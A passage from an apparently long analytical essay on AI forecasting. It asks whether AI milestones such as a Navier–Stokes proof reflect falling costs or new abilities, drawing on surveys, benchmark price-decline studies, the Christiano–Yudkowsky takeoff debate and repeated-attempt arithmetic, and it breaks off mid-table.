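There is little sign that the researchers had any price in mind. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly split their respondents into two groups. They asked one group how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other how likely it was to be feasible within fixed numbers of years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. If prices fall fivefold each year, that 17-year gap means a price difference of a factor of about 760 billion. The change of wording can hardly have altered anyone's opinion about prices that much.

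The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave dates that did not follow from their own cost estimates. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, but Cotra's model produced a date of around 2090 from their cost forecasts. The two dates rest on different definitions of advanced AI, but the 30-year gap suggests that the superforecasters did not work out their dates from costs, or at least not with Cotra's model.

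Forecasters mostly gave reasons about ability. LEAP's sceptics wrote that AI lacked the necessary concepts or architecture, and Todd's 7% rested partly on doubts about original ideas. Respondents to the 2054 survey may well have thought the same. To someone with that belief, the solution price is effectively infinite until AI acquires the missing ability. Their mistake is about when AI would acquire it, or whether the problem required it, and a factor of 10^19 is not a sensible description of that mistake.

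People may also have supplied part of what AI lacked. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on Navier–Stokes at the same time, insists the key ideas belong to two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. If Buckmaster is right, a researcher in 2024 could have been right that the problem needed a new human idea and wrong only about how soon AI could finish the work.

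AI researchers thought that cost mattered to progress in general. Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, but they gave substantial weight to all five inputs. The question was not about the price of any particular achievement.

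### Was everything solvable with enough computing?

A defender of the cost-reduction reading could answer that it doesn't matter what forecasters had in mind, because the task had a price whether or not they thought about it. The following is a reconstruction of one version of this argument, although it resembles the method of Bio Anchors.

1. If a theorem has a proof, some finite amount of computing would have found it at any earlier date.
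2. Any finite amount of computing has a price.
3. AI solves a problem when that price falls to what somebody will pay.
4. Anyone who forecast too late a date must have expected the price to stay above the ceiling for too long.
5. Therefore every timing surprise is a cost surprise.

Exhaustive search makes premise 1 true of provable theorems, but not of most other work. A program cannot list every possible wedding plan and reliably recognise a good one, and more computing cannot replace a measurement that nobody has taken. The defender can limit the argument to tasks whose results can be reliably checked. Finding a proof does not even require blind search, because a language model normally gives every possible next token, and therefore every proof, a nonzero probability.

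That chance can be extremely small. If a proof has 1,000 decisive steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10^301 attempts. At one cent per attempt, the solution price is 10^299 dollars. A later model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, for around $230. Nobody could have used the older model to prove the theorem, even though the change can be called a fall in price.

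Premise 2 is doubtful for sums of this size. A buyer can't spend 10^26 dollars on computing, because there aren't enough chips or power stations. The best reply is to treat the price as a unit of account, calculated by multiplying the number of operations needed by the current cost of each. Cotra's method started with an amount of computing that nobody could have bought in 2020, and it still gave a date that people could discuss and correct.

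Such a calculation can be no more accurate than the estimate of how much computing the task needs. Cotra's estimates covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. If costs fell fivefold a year, a range that wide would cover 29 years. For an unproved theorem, there may be no basis for an estimate until something comes close to proving it.

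Premise 3 leaves out other things that affect the date. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing a rumour, and may have benefited from human mathematicians' ideas. The defender can say that the rumour raised the ceiling and the ideas lowered the price. But by the same reasoning, a new type of model with an ability all earlier ones lacked would also count as just another thing that lowered the price.

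Premise 4 is true even for people who never thought about money. If AI will lack an essential ability until 2054, the price until then is infinite, which is above any ceiling. But the conclusion needs a correction, because a forecaster can be right about the price and wrong about the ceiling. It also doesn't follow that the forecaster expected a particular price and was off by some factor.

These repairs make the argument succeed only by making it empty. If 10 to the 299th power dollars counts as a price, then every provable theorem already had a price in 1950, and nothing AI proves could count as a new ability. The claim has content only if it includes a price limit and a date, for instance that the models of December 2024 could have proved the Navier–Stokes result for less than $10 billion.

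If the price fell steadily by a factor of five each year, it would have been about $110 million in December 2024, well within that limit. But the same calculation puts the price at $10 billion in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It is hard to believe that anyone could have bought this proof at that price with the language models available then. Either the price fell much faster than fivefold a year for part of the time, or no realistic amount of money could have bought the proof at the beginning. Projecting a recent price backwards can't settle the matter, because it assumes the steady fall that supporters of the breakthrough reading deny.

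### Measuring surprise

The number of years by which a forecast was wrong is also a poor measure of how surprised the forecaster should be. A better one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave beforehand to what happened:

surprise = −log2(p)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprise is the bit. A coin landing heads, which has a 50% chance, carries one bit of surprise, and two heads in a row, which has a 25% chance, carries two. The LEAP experts' 10% chance of a solution by 2027 corresponds to 3.3 bits, and Todd's 7% to 3.8.

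A median date does not show how much probability a forecaster gave to earlier dates. Two forecasters in 2024 might both give September 2035 as their median for an event that then happens in September 2026. Both have bell-shaped uncertainty, with a standard deviation of two years for one and ten years for the other. Both medians miss by nine years, but only the confident forecaster has been shown to be badly wrong, having given a date that early about one chance in 300,000 (18 bits of surprise). The uncertain forecaster had given it 18% (2.4 bits).

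The Metaculus forecast with a median of December 2035 was uncertain. It gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, or 1.9 bits of surprise. A solution as early as September 2026 was less likely and so more surprising, but calling it a "nine-year miss" makes the forecast sound worse than it was. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the median with two probabilities and their dates. Its example for the automation of all tasks or occupations is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

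### Why the date is not enough

Two histories of the Navier–Stokes proof are possible. In one, a buyer could have had it for $110 million in December 2024, and the price fell steadily to $6.5 million by the summer of 2026. In the other, no realistic sum would have bought it until that summer, when a new model brought the price down to $6.5 million. If nobody was willing to spend more than that, the proof appears on the same day in both histories, and each forecaster's surprise about the date, measured in bits, is the same.

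Earlier failures don't help much either. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) study how to predict the number of steps an AI agent will need to complete a task. They stop some runs when the budget runs out, so they know only that success would have taken more steps than the run used. Statisticians call such data right-censored.

The price of an unsolved problem is censored in the same way. If a group makes 200 independent attempts at $50 each and all fail, it can be 95% confident that its solution price at that size of attempt is above about $3,400. The failures give no upper limit. The price might be $20,000, or attempts of that size might never solve the problem.

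The events of 2026 make the two histories especially hard to tell apart. Two mathematicians had worked on the problem for a year with public models without reaching a complete solution, according to MIT Technology Review's *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？*. OpenAI then changed the model and the budget together. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the older model on the larger budget or the newer model on a small one.

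### Forecast questions with a budget

Forecasters could show which reading they hold if questions specified a budget as well as a date. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines a set of allowed budgets and a curve, G(B), for the average quality of a model's answers when the total cost is at most B. A forecasting site could ask for several points on such a curve, for example: "What is the chance that, by the end of 2027, AI could produce a computer-checked proof of this theorem for less than $10,000? For less than $1 million?"

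The table gives invented answers from two forecasters. One thinks AI lacks an idea that the proof needs, and the other thinks the main obstacle is cost.

| Budget | "AI lacks an idea" | "It costs too much" |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8% | 1% |
| $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 11% | 45% |
| $10 billion | 12% | 85% |

If both expect a budget ceiling of $1 million, they will both answer 10% when asked simply whether AI will prove the theorem by the end of 2027. They disagree only when the question specifies a different budget.

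Suppose AI then proves the theorem for less than $10,000. The forecaster who thought AI lacked an idea has a surprise of 3.64 bits, of which 3.06 come from AI being able to do it even for $10 billion and 0.58 from the low price. The forecaster who worried about expense has a surprise of 6.64 bits, with 0.23 from the ability and 6.41 from the price. The parts add up exactly because anything AI can do for $10,000 it can also do for $10 billion. This separates surprise about ability from surprise about cost, which isn't possible with a date.

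The main difficulty is finding out the answers. Nobody is likely to spend $10 billion on a theorem to settle a forecast, so a question about that budget would probably never be resolved. A forecasting site could count the question only if somebody spends the money. But people spend large sums on problems they already expect to solve, so the questions that counted would be about unusually promising problems.

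An organiser with a smaller budget could choose at random which problems to fund up to the full amount. If it funded one in ten, each result would count as ten. Lotan and colleagues use this kind of weighting to correct for the runs they stop early.

Another test is to try a newly solved problem on an older model. For example, after a new model proves a theorem, an evaluator could check whether the best public model of December 2025 can prove it with a budget of $1 million and no internet access. The older model cannot have seen the new proof in its training data, and the evaluator can run the test as long as the developer keeps that model available. Success would show that the ability already existed at that price. Failure would be weaker evidence that the ability is new, because a larger budget or better instructions might have worked.

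Organisers would also need to state in advance whether spending includes failed attempts, checking, human help and training, and whose prices apply. With a limit of $10 million, the answer to a question would change depending on whether it counted only the tokens OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes or those used on all the problems its agents attempted. The company's own figure of "millions of dollars" would be too imprecise to settle a question with a limit of $5 million.

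## How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

The calculations above assumed that the price of a given ability falls five- or tenfold a year. Those rates come from studies that track the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score as newer models replace older ones. Such studies have found yearly falls ranging from less than twofold to 900-fold, depending on the test, the score and the period.

### How to measure the trend

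A researcher picks a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model at each date that reaches that score, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the prices. The logarithm of a price that falls by the same factor every year follows a straight line.

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed score fell on six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 answered 33% of them correctly on its release in March 2023. The table lists each later model that matched or beat that score at a new lowest price.

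| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The line has the form

ln p = a − g·t

where p is the price, t is the time in years and a is the starting level. The best fit to these six points has g at about 3.7. Since e^3.7 is about 40, the price fell about 40-fold a year, which is the figure Epoch AI reports. The first and last prices alone would give 27-fold. Neither number describes the path very well, because the price fell by a factor of 46 between late February and early May 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months.

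Rates estimated from only a few models can be extreme. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fall range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the 900-fold figure appears to come from only four models over seven months, all at least as good as GPT-4o on the same science questions. The first three lowered the price from $7.50 to $2.19, and then Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, lowered it to 12 cents. Without Phi 4, a line through the other three gives about 30-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

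The choice of score matters too. Each GPQA Diamond question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4's 33% was only slightly better, which means the 40-fold figure measures how much the price of a poor performance fell.

Price comparisons over time should also use the cheapest model at each date. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on the ARC-AGI puzzles for about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 a task for a similar result. The price differs by a factor of 220, but o1-pro was expensive from the start and may never have been the cheapest way to score 21%.

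### The cost of a whole test

Epoch AI compared prices per token. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use far more tokens per question than earlier models, so an answer can become more expensive even if the price per token falls. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price available at the time. They recovered those prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, which tests models and tracks their prices.

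Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (an American mathematics contest for school pupils), and SWE-bench Verified. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models. The researchers left out free offers and price rises caused by a cheap provider no longer running an old model.

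They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

ln(price) = β0 + β1 · ln(q / (1 − q)) + β2 · t

Here q is the model's score as a fraction. The β1 term adjusts for differences in score, so that one estimate can include both strong and weak models. It uses q / (1 − q) because gaining one percentage point is usually harder near 100% than near 50%. The key coefficient is β2, the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for an unchanged score, which corresponds to −g in the simpler equation above.

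The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since buyers have little reason to choose such a model.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open models only | Open models, hardware savings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
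| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

A factor below one would mean that the price rose, so the programming data are compatible with no fall. With every model included, the falls shrink to 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were aiming for something other than low prices, such as speed.

The last two columns separate the causes. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies compete to sell access to the same model and cannot charge much more than it costs to run. A fall in the price of open models should therefore mostly reflect better technology. The 30% yearly fall in hardware prices accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Removing that factor leaves a factor of about three, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods, data and model designs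 that reduce the computing needed for the same result.

They attribute the remaining gap, between proprietary and open models, to competition that squeezed profit margins. Using all models in place of proprietary ones gives a rough version of the full split:

GPQA Diamond: 3.2 (methods) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition) ≈ 5.3

Mock AIME: 3.3 (methods) × 1.4 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

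The competition factor is the least certain, because it would also include any better methods that companies kept secret. The factor of three for methods depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, the hardware-adjusted price fell 1.9-fold on the mock AIME and rose slightly on GPQA Diamond.

Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scores in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. An ability that AI has only just acquired may therefore get cheaper much faster than the average rate. One possible reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token.

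Other ways of measuring give different rates. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by Mehmet Hamza Erol of the "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of a correct answer, which is close to the solution price. It fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. List prices fall more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which is a 1.9-fold and a 1.6-fold fall a year. These figures don't account for the yearly improvement in the models within each class.

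### Why the best models cost more to run

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose threefold to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the cost of reaching any fixed score falls, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Score | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 70% | not available | $1,000 | $100 |
| 90% | not available | not available | $10,000 |

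For example, a given score might cost a tenth as much a year after it is first reached, while someone who always buys the best result pays $100, then $1,000, then $10,000, because each new record needs much more computing than the last. Actual estimates of how fast the price of the best result rises depend on very few models, since only seven set records on GPQA Diamond during the period and five on each of the other tests.

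Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, the best-value models improved only about half as fast. Holding costs constant made much less difference on the other two tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers, improved models' performance in mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of each answer.

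Higher spending also makes a new achievement happen sooner. If the spending ceiling tripled every year, the proof in the earlier example would become affordable after about 21 months, instead of the three years it took under a flat ceiling.

Recent releases have both lowered and raised the price of a fixed ability. In December 2025, OpenAI charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. The company reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that a given quality of work still became cheaper on several tests, because the new model used fewer tokens. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the newer model used a third as many tokens on programming tasks, so it cost about the same overall and scored slightly higher. On Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, the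 two models scored the same and GPT-6 Astra cost more.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. At that pace, costs would fall about 10,000-fold in a year, but GPT-6 Astra is a misleading starting point because GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached the same score for less. Artificial Analysis had also changed the index in the meantime, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 61 to 57 without any change in the model. GPT-6.2 Sol was also three points worse at programming than its immediate predecessor.

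The strongest models remain fairly expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra, the second-best model on the index in November, cost about $4 a task, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

### From $4,500 to $11.64

In December 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that the price of a high score on them had fallen by a factor of about 390 in a year. In a statement that Willison quotes, it estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had cost $4,500 a puzzle to score 88% a year earlier. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. OpenAI's announcement gives the same factor.

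OpenAI never sold the version of o3 that produced the first result, so ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used, 5.7 billion for 100 puzzles, by another model's price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes two later changes to that price.

We can work out the token price behind the first published costs from a smaller run on 400 public puzzles. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives that run's cost as $6,677, and ARC Prize lists 111 million tokens for it, so the price was about $60 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro. One line of its table still shows $66,772 for the smaller run, which implies about $600 per million. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million. At these three prices, the 5.7 billion tokens would cost about $340,000,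 $3.4 million and $460,000, respectively.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, o3 preview | Fall to $11.64 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $3,420 | 290-fold |
| $600 (March 2025) | $34,200 | 2,900-fold |
| $80 (December 2025) | $4,560 | 390-fold |

The 390-fold fall came from using fewer tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro's output cost $168 per million tokens, about twice the price ARC Prize used for o3. At that price, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 output tokens, while the o3 preview used 57 million per puzzle, more than 800 times as many.

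The preview used so many because it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. With six attempts, it scored 75.7% for about $27 a puzzle. The extra attempts added 12 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 170. Measured from $27, the fall to GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 is little more than half, but GPT-5.2 Pro also scored much higher, and cheaper models may have reached 75.7% by then. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

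A far cheaper way to solve most of the puzzles may already have existed in 2024. ARC Prize reports that a large combination of low-cost contest entries could score 81% on a separate private set. The entrants had built these programs only for such puzzles. Whether the combination counts as the cheapest way to reach 81% depends on whether we are pricing the ability to solve ARC puzzles or the general reasoning they are meant to test.

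### Contest entries on small budgets

ARC Prize also runs contests that limit computing, which show how much better AI gets at a roughly fixed cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that contest systems have had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, and that the best scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports. GPT-5.2 Pro, with no such limit, had scored 54.2% in December 2025.

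One 2026 entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard after running for 12 hours on four L4 graphics processors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the entry, which started from an open model with 176 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Frieder removed parts of the model, stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each, and used distillation. Several AI agents then wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices.

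A similar system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules, in nine hours on one graphics card. Three months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a different set of the games for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test sets and conditions differ too much to calculate an exact fall in price, but nine hours on one card costs a tiny fraction of $26,000.

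These results are better evidence about the puzzles than about reasoning in general. Frieder did not train the model on the test games but did adapt the whole system to the contest, so there is no reason to expect the same compressed model to match GPT-6 Astra at other work. The o3 preview, the expensive system in the ARC-AGI-1 comparison, raises a similar problem because OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much the training had helped.

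### Efficiency in training

The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to methods is in running a model, while other researchers measure how much less computing it takes to train one. The two can differ because a developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes training more expensive but each answer cheaper.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the training gain. Most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so the researchers combined 38 of them into one scale. They gave each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

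score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They chose the values that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models.

They then related ability to F, the number of operations used in training:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k is how much ability rises with training compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes, so their differences in ability came mainly from training compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

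The central estimate is far above the 30% a year that Cotra assumed in Bio Anchors, but it is very uncertain. The first two Llama families give factors of five and four, and the third gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third family differed so much. They describe their result as higher than earlier estimates, including one Ho led in 2024, but broadly consistent with them.

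### Savings that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that k stays the same over time, so that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every size of training run. They acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong and that they had too little data to test it.

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. The mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of four in a run of 10^25. A university testing the design at the smaller scale would see almost no benefit, even though the design would cut a large company's bill by three-quarters at the larger scale.

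In the equation above, such a method raises k. If k rises by 10%, the factor by which the old method needs more computing to match a model trained with the new method is proportional to F^0.1, where F is the number of operations used to train the new model. A training run a thousand times larger then doubles the saving, even if the method doesn't improve further.

Measured efficiency therefore depends on how much computing the compared models use. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the new methods would look 2.5 times as efficient. The lower figure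 is relevant for predicting progress when computing stays fixed, as in some models of AI research. Davidson guesses that companies compare models only a few months apart, which would keep the difference small.

Scale dependence makes it harder to separate lower costs from new abilities. Suppose that models built with an old method stop improving at some level, however much computing they use, and that a new method gets past it. The old method could never catch up, so the saving is infinite and the gain is a breakthrough. The equation C = k · ln F + b cannot represent this case because it implies that any method can reach any ability with enough computing. Every gain therefore appears as a saving under this equation, as it does with effective compute in Bio Anchors.

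### What price trends leave out

A price series begins when a model first reaches the chosen score. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, so there is no 2022 price for scoring 88%. Extending the 390-fold yearly fall backwards would give about $700 million a puzzle for December 2022, but that estimate has the same weakness as the backward projection for Navier–Stokes.

In its article on o3, ARC Prize wrote that no amount of spending would have been enough with an earlier model: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." It called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and predicted that the cost would soon fall a great deal, so in its account a new ability came first and a cost reduction would follow. But it also mentioned that, years earlier, simple programs that tried out many possible rules could solve up to half of the puzzles. At least those puzzles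 could therefore be solved at a finite price before language models could solve them.

Averages of price declines leave out tasks that AI still cannot do, because those tasks have no price history. The five- to tenfold yearly fall applies only to tasks that some model could already do, and it gives no reason to expect that an unsolved task will become affordable on a similar schedule.

Early prices can be missing even for solved tasks. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. An ability that first cost $50,000 would appear there only after its price had fallen below that limit, and might seem to have been cheap from the start.

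Prices also differ from providers' costs. A company may sell at a loss to attract customers or charge a high margin while it has no rival, so prices can change suddenly without any change in the technology. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden fall in the price of mid-range GPQA Diamond scores that did not occur among open models, and suspected that competition caused it. Their estimates also reflect the cheapest provider's price, and a buyer who needs quick answers may have to pay more.

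Distillation causes a more basic problem for extending a price trend backwards. The price of a small model that learned from a large one doesn't include the cost of the large one, and the small model could not have existed in that form until someone had built its teacher. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate of training efficiency because the extra computing would have distorted it. Price studies usually keep them, since buyers care only about the price. Part of the fall in price therefore happened only because someone had first paid to train an expensive model that succeeded.

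## Whether an ability appears first in an expensive form

The cost-reduction reading assumes that AI can do a task expensively before it can do it cheaply. Researchers were debating a closely related assumption by 2018, and later experiments tested it on small tasks that a model can attempt thousands of times.

### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so someone would build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and it would change the world almost as much. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that this reasoning seems to have "a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception". He still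 gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

A worse version of an ability is different from an equally good version that costs more. Christiano made the claim about cost in an online conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He wrote that for almost all tasks "you can initially do them with lots of compute", and that better technology then reduces the amount. He suggested measuring AI progress by how fast the required compute falls. Yudkowsky replied that this would be "a cool thing to measure" but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

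Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded, but at that point it produced hardly any power. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, their number falls about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, whereas with a factor of 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. The first version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to start replacing other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was.

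They also disagreed about Go. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the numbers a few days later. Christiano said that Go programs had gained about one stone a year in playing strength between 1980 and 2015. DeepMind's first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was close to the trend. Its successor AlphaZero was far above the trend. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, while the earlier trend was about 200 points a year. Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero came about ten years early. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight to make the record look smooth, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014.

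Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in ability to increased spending, since individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected such jumps to become rare once companies were spending heavily on everything that mattered. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme case that was still plausible for AI, and noted that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky replied that a suitable graph, such as one of destruction per dollar of all military spending, could make the bomb look like business as usual too.

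Yudkowsky regarded the difference between chimpanzees and humans as important evidence for a sudden takeoff. Christiano called it the best argument for one, but a weak analogy. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans, yet have not built spacecraft that get even 10% of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will make each early AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky still thought the example showed that a small change in design can produce a very broad gain in ability. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticised Christiano's reply but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

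Most of these examples concern how useful an invention was, so they don't show whether it was expensive at first. The builders of the first reactor made it critical by adding more of the same materials, so quantity was enough. If Christiano is right about AlphaGo, anyone willing to pay for a large team could have had a strong Go program some years earlier. The chimpanzees best support the breakthrough reading, because no number of them would have built a spacecraft.

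By the end, the two sides agreed on the order of events but not on how much time would separate them. They discussed an AI that could improve itself to vastly greater ability in two hours, and a slower one that would need two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower one would come first, but not that it would clearly come more than two years before the faster one. If the interval is only a few hours, hardly anyone will have time to buy the expensive early version.

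Buyers may also not know what to pay for. Yudkowsky thought someone could spend $1 billion on the decisive method before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because important inventions often come from outside the areas that attract the most investment. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* defends Christiano's side even for entirely new kinds of AI. The commenter expects someone with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

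### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

With repeated attempts, a worse model can substitute for a better one at a higher cost. If attempts are independent, cost *a* dollars each and succeed with probability *p*, a solution costs *a*/*p* dollars on average. The table assumes that each attempt costs $1 and that a checker can recognise a correct answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average cost of a solution |
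|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10^15 | $10^15, about ten times the world's yearly output |

The last row effectively means never, because even at a hundredth of a cent per attempt, the average bill would be $100 billion. The actual bill also varies widely around the average. A buyer who can afford 1/p attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and needs about three times as many attempts for a 95% chance.

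Fairly ordinary differences in skill can separate these rows. If a solution has ten decisive steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right a quarter of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right one time in 32, it succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts. The weakest model would look only somewhat worse on any single step, but no buyer could use it to solve the whole problem.

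### Ten thousand attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how many more problems a weak model can solve with repeated attempts. They gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is usually called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

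Researchers normally estimate it from a larger batch. If C of N attempts at a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

which is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the batch include a correct one. With two correct attempts out of ten, for example, pass@3 is 53%. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

| Model | Tasks | One attempt | Many attempts |
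|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (faults in real software) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
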